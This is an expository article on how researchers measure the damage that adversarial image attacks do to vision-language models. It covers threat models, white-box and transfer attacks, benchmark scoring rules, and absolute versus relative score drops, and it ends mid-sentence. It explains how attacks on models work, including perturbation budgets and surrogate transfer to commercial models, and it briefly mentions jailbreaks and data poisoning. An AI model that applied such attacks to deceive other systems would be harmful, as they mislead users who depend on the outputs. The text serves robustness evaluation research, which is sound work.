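# Measuring how far an adversarial attack lowers a vision-language model's benchmark score

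## Attacks on vision-language models and how their effect is scored

A vision-language model takes an image and some text and returns text, a label, or a number for how well the two match. For example, a user might show it a photograph of a kitchen and ask how many chairs there are, and it answers "four". An adversarial attack alters the model's input, usually the image, so that the model does worse. It might miscount the chairs or describe a beach instead. Researchers measure the effect with a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a rule for marking the answers. They run the model on the original inputs and on the altered ones, then compare the scores.

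Some papers on these attacks measure the effect by subtracting the model's benchmark score under attack from its original score. Others report the share of attacks that succeeded, how close the model's answer came to one the attacker wanted, or how far a new attack outdid an old one. These results measure different things, but any of them can be given as a percentage. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the attacks work and how benchmarks score answers.

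### What the attacker changes

Most current vision-language models have two main parts. An image encoder turns the pixels into vectors (lists of numbers), and a language model uses those vectors and the text of the question to write an answer. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, attacked two open models with this design. One of them, LLaVA-1.5-13B, takes its image encoder from an earlier model, CLIP, and uses a thin layer to convert the encoder's output into input for the language model. CLIP itself does not generate text. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on 400 million image-text pairs to place matching images and captions close together in a shared space, so it can score how well any image matches any text by how close they are. Many larger models reuse an encoder of this sort and inherit its weaknesses.

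The best-known adversarial image predates vision-language models. In 2015, Goodfellow and colleagues took a photograph that an image classifier labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence and added noise too faint for a person to notice. The classifier then labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The researchers had calculated the noise from the classifier itself, although it looks random. An adversarial image differs from a merely bad one, such as a blurred photograph, because someone chose the change to make a model fail.

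### The threat model

Lowering a model's score is trivial if the attacker has no limits, since replacing a photograph with a black rectangle can make any model miscount the objects in it. Researchers therefore state a threat model, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, describe as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Writing for people who build defences, they argued that a defence proposed without a threat model is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. A claim that an attack is strong has much the same problem if it comes without a threat model.

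For images, papers usually limit the attacker's capability with a perturbation budget, ε, which is the most that any pixel value may change. Pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is written as a fraction of 255, so ε = 8/255 lets each value rise or fall by at most 8. Fox and colleagues tried six budgets between 2/255 and 255/255. They describe changes of up to 16/255 as generally near-imperceptible. A budget of 255/255 sets no limit, since any pixel may take any value. Carlini and colleagues concede that such budgets do not match real threats well. They defend them because they are precise, and because a model that fails under such small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

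An untargeted attack aims only for a wrong or worse answer, while a targeted attack aims for one particular answer chosen beforehand. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) writes both as searches for a change δ to the input X of a model F. The untargeted attacker looks for the δ within the budget that maximises the loss L(F(X + δ), Y), which grows as the model's output moves away from the correct output Y. The targeted attacker replaces Y with the chosen answer and minimises the loss. Targeted attacks are harder because fewer outputs count as success. If the attacker wants a kitchen photograph described as a beach, for example, most wrong descriptions don't count. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), which attacks through the image encoder alone, uses a language model to judge whether the description of the altered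 picture fits the attacker's target image.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's weights and can compute its gradients, meaning how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel. The standard white-box method, projected gradient descent (PGD), uses these gradients. In an untargeted attack, it repeatedly shifts the pixels in the direction that raises the loss and brings any change larger than ε back within that limit. Carlini and colleagues point out that computing the true worst case is usually intractable, so PGD finds a harmful image but not necessarily the most harmful one. A model's accuracy under PGD is therefore an upper bound on its accuracy against the best possible attack with the same budget.

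Outsiders do not have the weights of commercial models such as GPT-5 Mini or Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, but they can try a transfer attack. They compute the altered image on other models, called surrogates, and then show it to the target model. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses three versions of CLIP as surrogates, a perturbation budget of 16/255, and ten target models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Pro-Preview.

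How well an adversarial image transfers depends heavily on the target model. Dong and colleagues computed adversarial images on open image encoders in 2023, and Jain and colleagues list their success rates as 22% on Google's Bard, 26% on Bing, 45% on GPT-4V and 86% on ERNIE. White-box success rates tend to be much higher. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026) reports 100% against a version of CLIP on two datasets, both for matching texts to images and for matching images to texts. That result does not show how well the method works against a model whose weights the attacker lacks. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), a paper on transfer attacks, prints its white-box results in grey and notes that they are not the focus.

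### How benchmarks mark an answer

The score on multiple-choice questions is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. Free-form answers are harder to score. *Visual question answering* (2025), a survey of the field, gives the example of a model that answers "dog" when the answer key has "dogs". A program that compares strings may reject this answer, although any reader would accept it.

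Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, dealt with disagreement over answers by collecting ten human answers to every question and giving partial credit:

accuracy = min(n / 3, 1)

Here n is the number of the ten people who gave the same answer as the model. Suppose six people call a wall white, two call it tan and two call it off-white. "White" scores 1, "tan" scores 2/3 and "blue" scores 0. Before comparing answers, the program converts everything to lower case, turns number words into digits and strips punctuation and articles. The benchmark score is the average over all questions, usually given as a percentage. Agrawal and colleagues rejected softer measures of word similarity because those often group together words such as "left" and "right", and *StaR-KVQA* (2025) still uses the formula for the same reason. Agrawal and colleagues also applied it to their multiple-choice version,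 which offered 18 options per question, so that more than one option could earn credit.

The name "VQA accuracy" does not always refer to the original formula. Fox and colleagues say they report the standard metric, but their program gives full marks when the model's answer matches any single human answer, or when either answer contains the other. "Tan" therefore scores 1, and, if the rule is read literally, "no" also scores 1 where a person wrote "snow". Scores under this rule are never lower than under the original formula, but the published averages do not show the size of any difference.

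Captions can't be scored by matching them to a short answer. *CIDEr* (2014) introduced a score that compares a model's caption with several human captions of the same image. It counts the sequences of one to four words in each caption and gives less weight to sequences that are common across the dataset. It then takes the cosine similarity between the weighted counts, which is 1 when their proportions agree exactly and 0 when the captions share no sequences. In *Microsoft COCO Captions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) adopted a variant, CIDEr-D, which penalises differences in length and multiplies the result by 10. They also collected an extra human caption for each test image and scored it as if a model had written it. These captions averaged 0.854 against five other human captions per image, and 0.910 on the set with forty. A CIDEr-D score of 0.85 is therefore close to what human captions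 received in the five-caption comparison, and does not mean that 85% of the captions are right.

Shared wording is an imperfect measure of shared meaning. If an attack changes "a man riding a horse on a beach" to "a man riding a cow on a beach", most of the word sequences stay the same. *XSPA* (2026) makes this criticism of exact-match and word-overlap scores in general, and proposes combining them with a judge of meaning.

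CLIP similarity is the cosine similarity between two vectors from CLIP's encoders, so it doesn't rely on counting words. A successful attack should lower the score when the model's caption is compared with the correct one, and raise it when the caption is compared with the attacker's target text.

Retrieval recall measures how well a model searches. Given a caption, the model ranks a collection of images, and recall at k, or R@k, is the share of searches in which the right image ranks among the first k. Searches can also run from image to text. *On Success and Simplicity* instead uses the label R@10 for an attack success rate, the share of originally correct matches that the attack pushed out of the top ten, so a 90% in those columns means the model lost 90% of those matches.

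| Score | Range | A higher value means |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 0 to 100% | better model |
| VQA accuracy | 0 to 100% | better model |
| CIDEr-D | 0 to 10 | better model |
| CLIP similarity to the correct text | −1 to 1 | better model |
| CLIP similarity to the attacker's target text | −1 to 1 | stronger attack |
| Retrieval recall (R@k) | 0 to 100% | better model |
| Attack success rate | 0 to 100% | stronger attack |

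### Clean score, attacked score and percentage point

The clean score is a model's benchmark score on unaltered inputs. The attacked score is the same model's score on the same items after the attack has altered them. In the experiment by Fox and colleagues, LLaVA answered 437 of 500 questions correctly (87.4%) on clean images and 384 (76.8%) after a white-box PGD attack with ε = 16/255.

The difference is 10.6 percentage points, the unit for one percentage minus another. The model started with 437 questions' worth of credit and lost 53, a relative fall of about 12.1 percent. For the same point drop, a lower clean score would widen the gap between the two figures. If a paper reports "a 10.6% drop", readers can't tell whether it means percentage points or a relative fall. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests models on corrupted images with no attacker involved, avoids this ambiguity by stating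 that its accuracy drops are in percentage points.

### One column, many measures

The March 2026 survey by Jain and colleagues puts results in all these units into one appendix table. The table covers 65 works, with a column for the attacker's knowledge and a last column headed "Impact on Performance". Most entries in that last column are attack success rates. Others read "Accuracy drop up to 60%", "Semantic similarity score up to 0.879", "Caption Retrieval Recall Drop 90%" and "Almost 60% garble rate". A few give only a percentage without naming the metric, one reads "Consistently high", and one reads "Not provided".

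Sorting such a column does not reliably rank the attacks, even when the entries all describe lost performance. For an attack by Zhang and colleagues, the table gives a fall from 78% to 44.85% on the model InstructBLIP, which is 33.15 percentage points, or 42.5% of the clean score. For an attack by Cheng and colleagues, it gives "Performance drop up to 42%". The entry does not specify whether the 42% is a share of the clean score, which would make the two attacks nearly equal, or percentage points, which would make the second drop almost nine points larger. Ranking is also difficult because "up to" marks the best result over some set of models or settings, while other rows give averages.

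The similarity of 0.879 cannot be ranked because the entry omits which two things the score compares, so it is unclear whether a high value means a stronger attack. Another row reads "High Defense Success Rate (3%)". If the 3% is the defence's success rate, the small number presumably indicates a strong attack.

Even the rows labelled as success rates are not comparable with one another. Some count wrong descriptions of a picture, others count jailbreaks, in which the model produces content that its developers trained it to refuse, and others count the effects of poisoned training data. An entry of 91% for jailbreaks on a white-box model and one of 45% for wrong descriptions on GPT-4V differ in the attack's goal, the attacker's knowledge and the target model, so the gap between them cannot be attributed to any one of these differences.

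The survey offers the table as a summary of the literature and does not claim to rank it, so none of this is a serious criticism. Jain and colleagues themselves list fragmented evaluation protocols among the field's open problems, and they consider the fragmentation worse in work on audio and video than in work on vision-language models.

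## The drop from clean to attacked score

The absolute drop is the clean score minus the attacked score, so a positive drop means the model did worse on the altered inputs. Fox and colleagues call this the accuracy drop and use it as their key indicator of how susceptible a model is, although their tables print losses with a minus sign, as in −10.6. *VLM-RobustBench* applies the same subtraction to ordinary corruptions such as blur, noise and resizing.

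### Why researchers subtract

The attacked score alone mixes the damage from the attack with mistakes the model would make anyway. Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, the second model in the experiment by Fox and colleagues, got 63.8% of the questions wrong under a PGD attack with ε = 16/255. It got 57.2% wrong on the clean images, so the attack lowered its score by only 6.6 points. LLaVA got 23.2% wrong under the same attack, but its score fell by more, 10.6 points.

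Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn about the opposite case in *R-Bench*, a benchmark of blurred, noisy and otherwise distorted photographs. A strong model's score can drop a lot on distorted images and still be good, because its score on the clean images was so high. They describe such a model as powerful but not robust.

The drop is also in the same unit as the benchmark score, so readers can convert it into a concrete quantity, such as a number of questions. *VLM-RobustBench* uses 869 questions from MMBench, a multiple-choice benchmark of perception and reasoning, so a drop of one percentage point is about 8.7 questions.

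When two attacks run on the same model, with the same items and settings, the clean score cancels. Write S for the clean score and A₁ and A₂ for the two attacked scores:

(S − A₁) − (S − A₂) = A₂ − A₁

LLaVA's clean score was 87.4%. Under attack, it fell 8.4 points to 79.0% at ε = 8/255 and 10.6 points to 76.8% at ε = 16/255. Doubling ε therefore lowered the score by another 2.2 points.

This only works if S is the same number in both brackets. Fox and colleagues had to restart their evaluation of Llama 3.2 Vision at ε = 255/255 after an interruption, and the new run drew a fresh random sample of 500 questions. The clean score was 41.6% on the new sample and 42.8% on the earlier one, a difference they attribute to sampling. They correctly subtracted the attacked score of 31.4% from the new clean score, which gave a drop of 10.2 points. At ε = 4/255, on the earlier sample, the attacked score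 was 32.4% and the drop was 10.4 points. The smaller budget therefore looks slightly more harmful when judged by the drops, but the larger one looks more harmful when judged by the attacked scores. Because the choice of questions alone shifted the clean score by 1.2 points, neither ranking is very reliable.

### What the drop counts

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, each marked right or wrong, and a model answers all of them before and after an attack. Every item falls into one of four groups:

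| | Right after the attack | Wrong after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Right on the clean input** | a = 480 | b = 220 |
| **Wrong on the clean input** | c = 40 | d = 260 |

With n for the total number of items, the scores are:

clean score = (a + b) / n = 700 / 1,000 = 70.0%

attacked score = (a + c) / n = 520 / 1,000 = 52.0%

absolute drop = (b − c) / n = 180 / 1,000 = 18.0 percentage points

The a items count towards both scores and cancel, and the d items count towards neither. The drop therefore depends only on the number of answers the attack made wrong minus the number it corrected. In this example, the attack made 220 answers wrong and corrected 40, so 260 answers changed correctness, but the drop reflects only the difference of 180.

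An attack can turn some of the model's wrong answers into right ones. Fox and colleagues describe their attack as making the model's current prediction less likely. If that prediction is wrong, the attack can push the model to the right answer. On multiple-choice questions, almost any disturbance that changes the model's choice will sometimes switch it to the correct option by chance.

The same two scores can come from very different tables. If c were 0, b would be 180, and the attack would have broken 180 answers and repaired none. At the other extreme, c could be 300, with a = 220, b = 480 and d = 0. The attack would then have changed the correctness of 780 answers, breaking 480 and repairing all 300 that were wrong before. In both cases the clean score is 70.0%, the attacked score is 52.0%, and the drop is 18.0 points.

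*VLM-RobustBench* reports this split for its corruptions, calling b/n the rate of harmful flips and c/n the rate of helpful flips. Two of the corruptions, equalize and autocontrast, automatically adjust an image's tones. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of professional-level questions with ten options each, their average drops over nine models are both near zero, at 0.1 and −0.2 points respectively. Yet equalize changed the correctness of about one answer in nineteen, with 2.7% harmful flips and 2.6% helpful ones, while autocontrast changed about one in 110, with 0.3% and 0.6%. The drop is closer to the rate of harmful flips when helpful flips are rare. For example, turning MMBench images upside down gave 12.4% harmful flips and 2.0% helpful ones, for a drop of 10.4 points.

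When a benchmark gives partial credit, the drop is the average, over all items, of the clean score minus the attacked score. Under the original VQA formula, for example, an answer can fall from full credit to two-thirds. A drop of 18.0 points on 1,000 questions could therefore come from 180 answers that each lost full credit or 540 that each lost a third of it.

Li and colleagues use two other measures that can be calculated from the same table. Their "absolute robustness" is the score on distorted images, (a + c)/n, or 52% in the example. Their "relative robustness" multiplies the score of the model's original answer by the agreement between its answers before and after distortion. On a multiple-choice item both factors are 0 or 1, and the product is 1 only if the model was right both times, so the average is a/n, or 48%. Despite their names, neither measure is a drop. Li and colleagues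 included the original score because a model that gives the same wrong answer before and after distortion would get a perfect score for agreement alone.

The table also shows the largest possible drop, which is the clean score, because an attack can only break answers that the model had right. Llama 3.2 Vision could lose at most 42.8 points in most of the runs by Fox and colleagues, while LLaVA could lose 87.4. Meta reports 75.2% for the Llama model on the full benchmark, and Fox and colleagues suspect that their prompt format, image preprocessing or generation settings explain most of the shortfall. They argue that measuring each model's change from its own clean score mitigates the problem. I think that is only partly true of their comparison, because Llama got more than half of the questions wrong before the attack, and the attack could not lower its score on those. The relative drop,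 which is the drop divided by the clean score, is one attempt to allow for this.

### What else changes between the two runs

An adversarial image often goes through several steps that the clean image does not. A typical attack program shrinks the photograph to the size the image encoder expects, computes the perturbation at that size and saves the result as a new file. The evaluation program then loads the file and may resize it again. If the clean score comes from the original photographs, the two runs differ in resizing and file format as well as in the perturbation, so the difference between their scores does not measure the effect of the attack alone.

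*VLM-RobustBench*, whose first version dates from March 2026, gives an idea of how far such steps can lower a score. It tests 49 kinds of image change, most of them at three severity levels, and reports drops of up to 34 points on MMBench from what it calls a resampling operation or mild geometric distortion. A later version, with 15 models including GPT-5.4-mini, reports the same maximum. The word "mild" needs some qualification, because the 34-point drop comes from upsampling (enlarging the image by interpolation) at the highest severity, a scale factor of 6. At the lowest severity, a factor of 1.5, the nine models in the main comparison lost between 1.8 and 4.5 points.

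A few points still matter when the attack itself lowers the score by seven or ten. Re-encoding seems less dangerous, at least on this benchmark. JPEG compression lowered the Qwen and InternVL models' scores by less than one point on average, even at a quality setting of 20, where the damage is easy to see. But the weakest setting of glass blur, which jumbles neighbouring pixels slightly, lowered the nine models' scores by 8.1 points on average. An experimenter therefore can't tell whether a processing step is harmless just by looking at the images.

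A control run isolates the effect of the perturbation by keeping everything else the same. The most basic control sends the clean images through the whole attack pipeline with the perturbation set to zero. The program resizes, saves and reloads them exactly as it would adversarial images, and the model answers the same questions with the same prompt. If the score still falls, the pipeline caused the drop.

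Another control replaces the perturbation with random noise of the same size, because noise might confuse the model even if it isn't optimised. For a budget of ε, the experimenter can add either +ε or −ε to each pixel value at random and clip the result to the valid range. Noise drawn uniformly from the interval between −ε and +ε makes a weaker comparison, because it changes each value by only half as much on average.

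With made-up scores for the two controls, the earlier example might look like this:

| Condition | Score | Loss from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 70.0% | – |
| Pipeline with no perturbation | 67.0% | 3.0 points |
| Pipeline with random noise | 66.5% | 0.5 points |
| Pipeline with the attack's perturbation | 52.0% | 14.5 points |

The absolute drop from the original images is 18.0 points. Adding the perturbation to otherwise identical processing accounts for 15.0 of those points, and 14.5 depend on the attacker choosing the perturbation rather than drawing it at random. These figures hold only for this pipeline. Resizing and compression can also weaken an adversarial perturbation, so the same attack might lower the score more if the model received the pixels directly.

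At small budgets, random noise probably lowers the score only slightly. The weakest Gaussian noise in *VLM-RobustBench* has a standard deviation of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 5/255. Average accuracy on MMBench was marginally higher with this noise, though the paper treats gains this small as possibly due to chance. Gaussian noise has no hard limit on how much it can change a pixel, so it is only roughly comparable to an attack with a budget of 5/255. Even so, a ten-point drop under an attack of about that size would be hard to attribute to random noise.

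At larger budgets, random noise alone can lower scores. The strongest setting of shot noise, which imitates low-light photography, lowered scores by an average of 5.1 points for the Qwen models and 12.9 for Google's Gemma. Some of the 20.0 points LLaVA lost to PGD at ε = 128/255 may therefore have come from the amount of noise alone, and a random-noise run at the same budget would show how much.

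The model's own randomness can also affect the drop. Some models choose their words partly by chance, so they can answer correctly on a clean image in one run and incorrectly in the next. Both b and c would then be above zero even without an attack. *VLM-RobustBench* turns this randomness off for its main comparisons. For models that need randomness, a second run on the clean images shows how many answers change by chance.

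### Why each item needs a clean version

An adversarial attack starts from a clean image, so every attacked image has a clean version to compare it with. Designers of benchmarks for real-world image damage have to include the clean versions deliberately. *CLEAR* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MMD-Bench, which applies 16 kinds of corruption, at three severity levels, to six existing benchmarks. Bagel, an open model that interprets and generates images, averaged 66.86 on the clean versions and 59.57 at the highest severity, a drop of 7.29 points.

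The clean scores are particularly useful for judging the method that Hao and colleagues propose, which trains Bagel to generate a cleaner internal version of a bad image before answering. Training raised the score on badly corrupted images by 5.39 points to 64.96, but it also raised the clean score by 3.41 points to 70.27. The drop shrank from 7.29 to 5.31, so only about 2 points of the gain are specific to corrupted images. Without the clean scores, the whole gain could be mistaken for robustness. Hao and colleagues give the new drop as 5.56 in their text and 5.31 in their table, but they print both scores, so readers can subtract them and confirm that the table is right.

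They justify MMD-Bench partly by comparing it with R-Bench, which they describe as having no clean counterparts and a single severity level. They are right to want clean counterparts, but their description of R-Bench is wrong. To build R-Bench, Li and colleagues collected high-quality reference images, filtered out any that were already distorted, and then produced distorted versions at three strengths. They state that testing robustness requires images from before and after distortion. *Robust-U1* (2026), which trains a model to recover corrupted images, also reports its R-Bench results at three intensity levels.

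The criticism may apply to the part of R-Bench that Hao and colleagues used. They call it R-Bench-Dis, which suggests that it contains only the distorted images. Bagel scored 61.64 on it. Without a clean score on the same questions, that result could reflect heavy damage to a strong model or almost no damage to a weaker one, so their table of drops covers only the six MMD-Bench sets.

Comparing scores at different severity levels can't replace a comparison with a clean score. On R-Bench's multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o scored 81.8% at low distortion and 73.9% at high distortion. Li and colleagues divided their samples evenly among the three distortion strengths, so the two scores appear to come from different questions. Some of the 7.9-point difference may therefore be due to harder questions in the high-distortion group. Separating that from the effect of the distortion requires testing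 the model on each question's undistorted reference image.

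## Comparing models whose clean scores differ

With S for the clean score and A for the attacked score, the relative drop and the share of the score that the model retains are:

relative drop = (S − A) / S

share retained = A / S = 1 − relative drop

A model that falls from 70.0% to 52.0% loses 18.0 percentage points, or 25.7% of its clean score, and retains 74.3%. Ranking models by relative drop gives the same order as ranking them by share retained, so a paper can report either. Ranking by points lost can give a different order, but only if the models' clean scores differ.

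### Dividing by the clean score

Drops measured in percentage points can mislead when an attack brings scores close to zero. Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, had three models caption photographs, then tested whether each caption could pick out one of the photograph's human-written captions from the whole collection. InstructBLIP's captions did so for 37.82% of clean images and BLIP2-T5's for 32.34%. After a strong PGD attack (ε = 0.2, or 51/255), these scores fell to 0.18% and 0.1%. InstructBLIP's drop is 5.4 points larger, but only because its clean score was higher. The relative drops are 99.5% and 99.7%, and neither model can still do the task.

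In *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)*, Ishmam, Tashdeed and colleagues (2024) tested six models on 16,000 questions about images with 14 kinds of ordinary corruption. They reported the relative drop, which divides the drop by the clean score, because in their view it separates a model's robustness from its base performance and makes the evaluation fairer.

| Model | Clean score | Average score | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
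|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 71.3% | 65.7% | 5.6 points | 7.76% |
| LLaVA-7B | 78.3% | 71.8% | 6.5 points | 8.35% |
| BLIP | 78.2% | 71.0% | 7.2 points | 9.29% |
| LLaVA-13B | 79.8% | 72.5% | 7.3 points | 9.21% |
| VLE | 77.1% | 69.3% | 7.8 points | 10.17% |
| PNP | 64.8% | 44.6% | 20.2 points | 31.19% |

The two measures give almost the same ranking here. Only BLIP and LLaVA-13B trade places, and they were nearly level anyway. Five of the six clean scores lie between 71.3% and 79.8%, so dividing by them changes little. (The average scores match the paper's own error tables only if the clean images count as a sixth severity level alongside the five corrupted ones. This makes every drop a sixth smaller than it would be on corrupted images alone, but leaves the ranking unchanged.)

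In an appendix, Ishmam and colleagues explain that they prefer a relative difference because, unlike a plain difference, it does not depend on the model's base accuracy. But they are describing another measure, First-Drop, which divides the increase in errors at the mildest severity by the clean error rate. Dividing by errors instead of correct answers can reverse a comparison. Suppose two models each lose 5 points, one from 90% and the other from 50%. Their relative drops in accuracy are 5.6% and 10%, so the stronger model looks more robust. Measured by errors, the weaker model looks more robust, because its error rate rises by only a tenth, from 50% to 55%, while the stronger model's rises by half, from 10% to 15%.

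The two ratios can't both be independent of clean accuracy. A ratio is independent of it only if the drop in accuracy tends to grow in proportion to the ratio's denominator. Researchers would have to test many models to find out whether it does.

The main objection to the relative drop is that a weak model can lose a large share of its score by losing only a few points. Cui and colleagues also asked LLaVA to name the main object in photographs, and it was right for 87.51% of the COCO images and 28.10% of the ImageNet images. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, another white-box method, lowered its accuracy by 6.9 points on COCO and 7.1 on ImageNet. Those similar losses are relative drops of 8% and 25%.

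The absolute drop is more useful to someone who has to deal with the model's mistakes, since the attack adds about seven per hundred images on either dataset. The relative drop, a quarter on ImageNet, better shows how much of an ability survives.

A low clean score also makes the relative drop more sensitive to sampling noise. On 500 questions, one answer is worth 0.2 points for any model, which is 0.23% of a clean score of 87.4% but 0.47% of a clean score of 42.8%. If part of the clean score comes from lucky guesses, the denominator also includes points that the attack may be unable to remove.

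### LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision

The experiment by Fox and colleagues shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Each relative drop below is the drop in score divided by the model's clean score, which was 87.4% for LLaVA and 42.8% for Llama (41.6% in Llama's separate run at ε = 255/255).

| ε | LLaVA attacked score | LLaVA drop | LLaVA relative drop | Llama attacked score | Llama drop | Llama relative drop |
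|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 7.0 points | 8.0% | 36.2% | 6.6 points | 15.4% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 8.4 points | 9.6% | 33.0% | 9.8 points | 22.9% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 10.6 points | 12.1% | 36.2% | 6.6 points | 15.4% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 20.0 points | 22.9% | 37.4% | 5.4 points | 12.6% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 36.0 points | 41.2% | 31.4% | 10.2 points | 24.5% |

At ε = 16/255, LLaVA lost more points than Llama (10.6 against 6.6) but a smaller share of its clean score (12.1% against 15.4%). The two measures also give opposite rankings at 2/255. At 4/255, the remaining budget, Llama lost 10.4 points, or 24.3%. Fox and colleagues say that LLaVA's drop grew steadily with ε, which puts it between 7.0 and 8.4 points at 4/255, so LLaVA lost less by both measures.

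Llama was more robust at four of the six budgets when the drop was measured in points. By relative drop, LLaVA was more robust at all four budgets up to 16/255, and Llama was more robust only at the two largest, where the changes to the image are easier to see.

Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama was more robust in this setup, particularly at high perturbation levels, although LLaVA kept the higher score at every budget. In one passage they base this on "the relative decrease in performance", but the figures they give for it, 36.0 and 10.4, are in points. The conclusion also holds for relative drops at the two largest budgets, but at 2/255 and 16/255 it holds only when drops are measured in points. They tentatively credit Llama's more complex link between image encoder and language model, along with its much larger training set. They also suggest that whatever gave LLaVA its high clean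 score may have made it less robust.

The Llama figures are also open to doubt, because its clean score was 32.4 points below the one Meta reports, probably because of how Fox and colleagues ran it. Suppose a better prompt restored the missing points. If the attack at 16/255 still lowered the score by 6.6 points, Llama's relative drop would be 8.8%, and it would look more robust than LLaVA by both measures. If the attack still removed 15.4% of the clean score, the absolute drop would be 11.6 points, and LLaVA would look more robust by both. The experiment doesn't show which is more likely.

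Llama's drop also doesn't grow with ε, going from 6.6 points to 10.4, 9.8, 6.6, 5.4 and 10.2 as the budget rises. Fox and colleagues read this as stability under stronger perturbations. But a larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so the best possible attack can't become weaker as ε grows. An attacker with a budget of 128/255 could reuse the images from the 4/255 run and lower the score by 10.4 points instead of 5.4, assuming that both runs used the same questions, as their identical clean scores suggest. Llama's relative drop at 128/255 would then be at least 24.3%, slightly more than LLaVA's 22.9%. The erratic figures more likely mean that PGD worked poorly on Llama, which calls for the usual checks for a weak attack.

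Fox and colleagues' clean score for LLaVA-1.5-13B, 87.4%, is also unusually high. The same model scored 79.8% on VQA v2 questions in tests by Ishmam and colleagues and 78.43% in tests by Cui and colleagues. Fox and colleagues estimate their sampling error at 3 to 4 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Their lenient marking rule may explain part of it. That rule can also raise the attacked scores by an unknown amount, so the relative drop could be larger or smaller under the original VQA formula.

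The same kind of reversal appears in results without these problems. On TextVQA, a benchmark of questions about text in images, Cui and colleagues report that PGD at ε = 8/255 lowered LLaVA's score from 62.14% to 51.44% and InstructBLIP's from 35.23% to 26.99%. LLaVA lost more points (10.7 against 8.2) but a smaller share of its score (17% against 23%). However, they attacked only the image encoders, which differ between the two models. On the task used to craft the images, the attack cut the accuracy of InstructBLIP's encoder to 0.44% and LLaVA's to 10.30%, so InstructBLIP was probably tested more harshly. BLIP2-T5, which has an encoder like InstructBLIP's and was attacked in the same way, fell from 45.14% to 38.46%, a smaller loss than InstructBLIP's in both points and share.

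The absolute drop can make a model look worse even when it scores higher both with and without the attack. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) fitted the same language model with different image encoders and attacked each combination. Two of the encoders, FARE and Sim-CLIP, are versions of CLIP trained on adversarial images. On COCO captions, with CIDEr scores multiplied by 100, the model with FARE fell from 117.26 to 18.03 at ε = 8/255, and the model with Sim-CLIP fell from 106.80 to 14.96. FARE's absolute drop is 7.4 points larger, but its relative drop is slightly smaller, at 84.6% against 86.0%. Anyone choosing between the two for this task could ignore both kinds of drop, because FARE scored higher with and without the attack.

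### Reading the figure in brackets

Papers often print a loss in brackets after the attacked score, but the brackets don't show whether the loss is in percentage points or relative to the clean score. For LLaVA's object naming on COCO, Cui and colleagues print 48.25 followed by "(-45)". The clean score was 87.51%, so the model lost 39.3 points, or 45% of its score. Fox and colleagues print "(-7.0)" after LLaVA's score of 80.4% at ε = 2/255. That loss is in points, and the relative drop is 8.0%. The two bracketed numbers therefore can't be compared directly.

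According to the caption of Cui and colleagues' table, the brackets give the percentage change from the score before the attack. The table also includes both scores, so readers can find the mistakes. For example, InstructBLIP's score on the MME benchmark falls from 1,248 to 704, a loss of 44%, but the figure in brackets is 30%, so either that figure or the attacked score must be wrong.

Even an explicit percentage may not use the clean score as its base. To measure resistance to ordinary corruptions, Malik and colleagues use:

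corruption drop = (S₁ − S₅) / S₁ × 100

Here S₁ is the score at the mildest severity and S₅ the score at the harshest, so the result leaves out any damage that occurs at the mildest severity. In the tables by Ishmam and colleagues, LLaVA-13B scored 79.8% on clean images, 70.0% with the mildest zoom blur and 55.1% with the harshest. The score with the harshest blur is 31% below the clean score but only 21% below the score with the mildest blur.

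PNP is a more extreme case. It scored 64.8% on clean images, 43.0% after the mildest brightness change and 41.2% after the harshest. The harshest score is 36% below the clean score and 4% below the mildest one. The 4% may be the better estimate of the effect of brightness, because the mildest change lowered the other five models' scores by no more than a point. PNP lost between 22 and 25 points at the mildest setting of all 14 corruptions, which suggests that something else differed between its clean and corrupted runs. Using S₁ as the base would remove such a difference, since both scores come from corrupted images, but it would also remove any real damage from mild corruption.

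In their corruption table, Malik and colleagues give only these percentages, not the scores. They write that the ordinary CLIP encoder performed best on every type of corruption, but in the table their own encoder has the smaller drop on five of the fifteen types. Both could be true if they were comparing caption scores, but readers can't check this from the table.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) reports in its abstract that a defence raises scores under attack by an average of 28 CIDEr points on captioning and "11.7% in VQA accuracy". It is similarly unclear here whether the VQA figure is in percentage points or is a relative gain. For a baseline model that scores 22% under attack, a gain of 11.7 points would give 33.7%, while a relative gain of 11.7% would give 24.6%.

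### Effective robustness and relative robustness

Another way to allow for unequal clean scores is to estimate how well models with a given clean score usually do. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) developed this approach with 204 image classifiers in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. A distribution shift is a change in the kind of data a model sees, such as a second set of photographs that other people collected differently.

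Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two models. The first scores 0.80 on the standard test and 0.75 on the shifted one, and the second scores 0.90 and 0.76. The second model scores slightly higher on the shifted test, but it loses 14 points while the first loses 5. Taori and colleagues want a measure that identifies the first model as more robust. The relative drops, 6% for the first and 16% for the second, would also identify it as more robust.

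They did not settle for either kind of drop, because more accurate models also tend to score higher after a shift. Their measure, effective robustness, compares each model with that trend:

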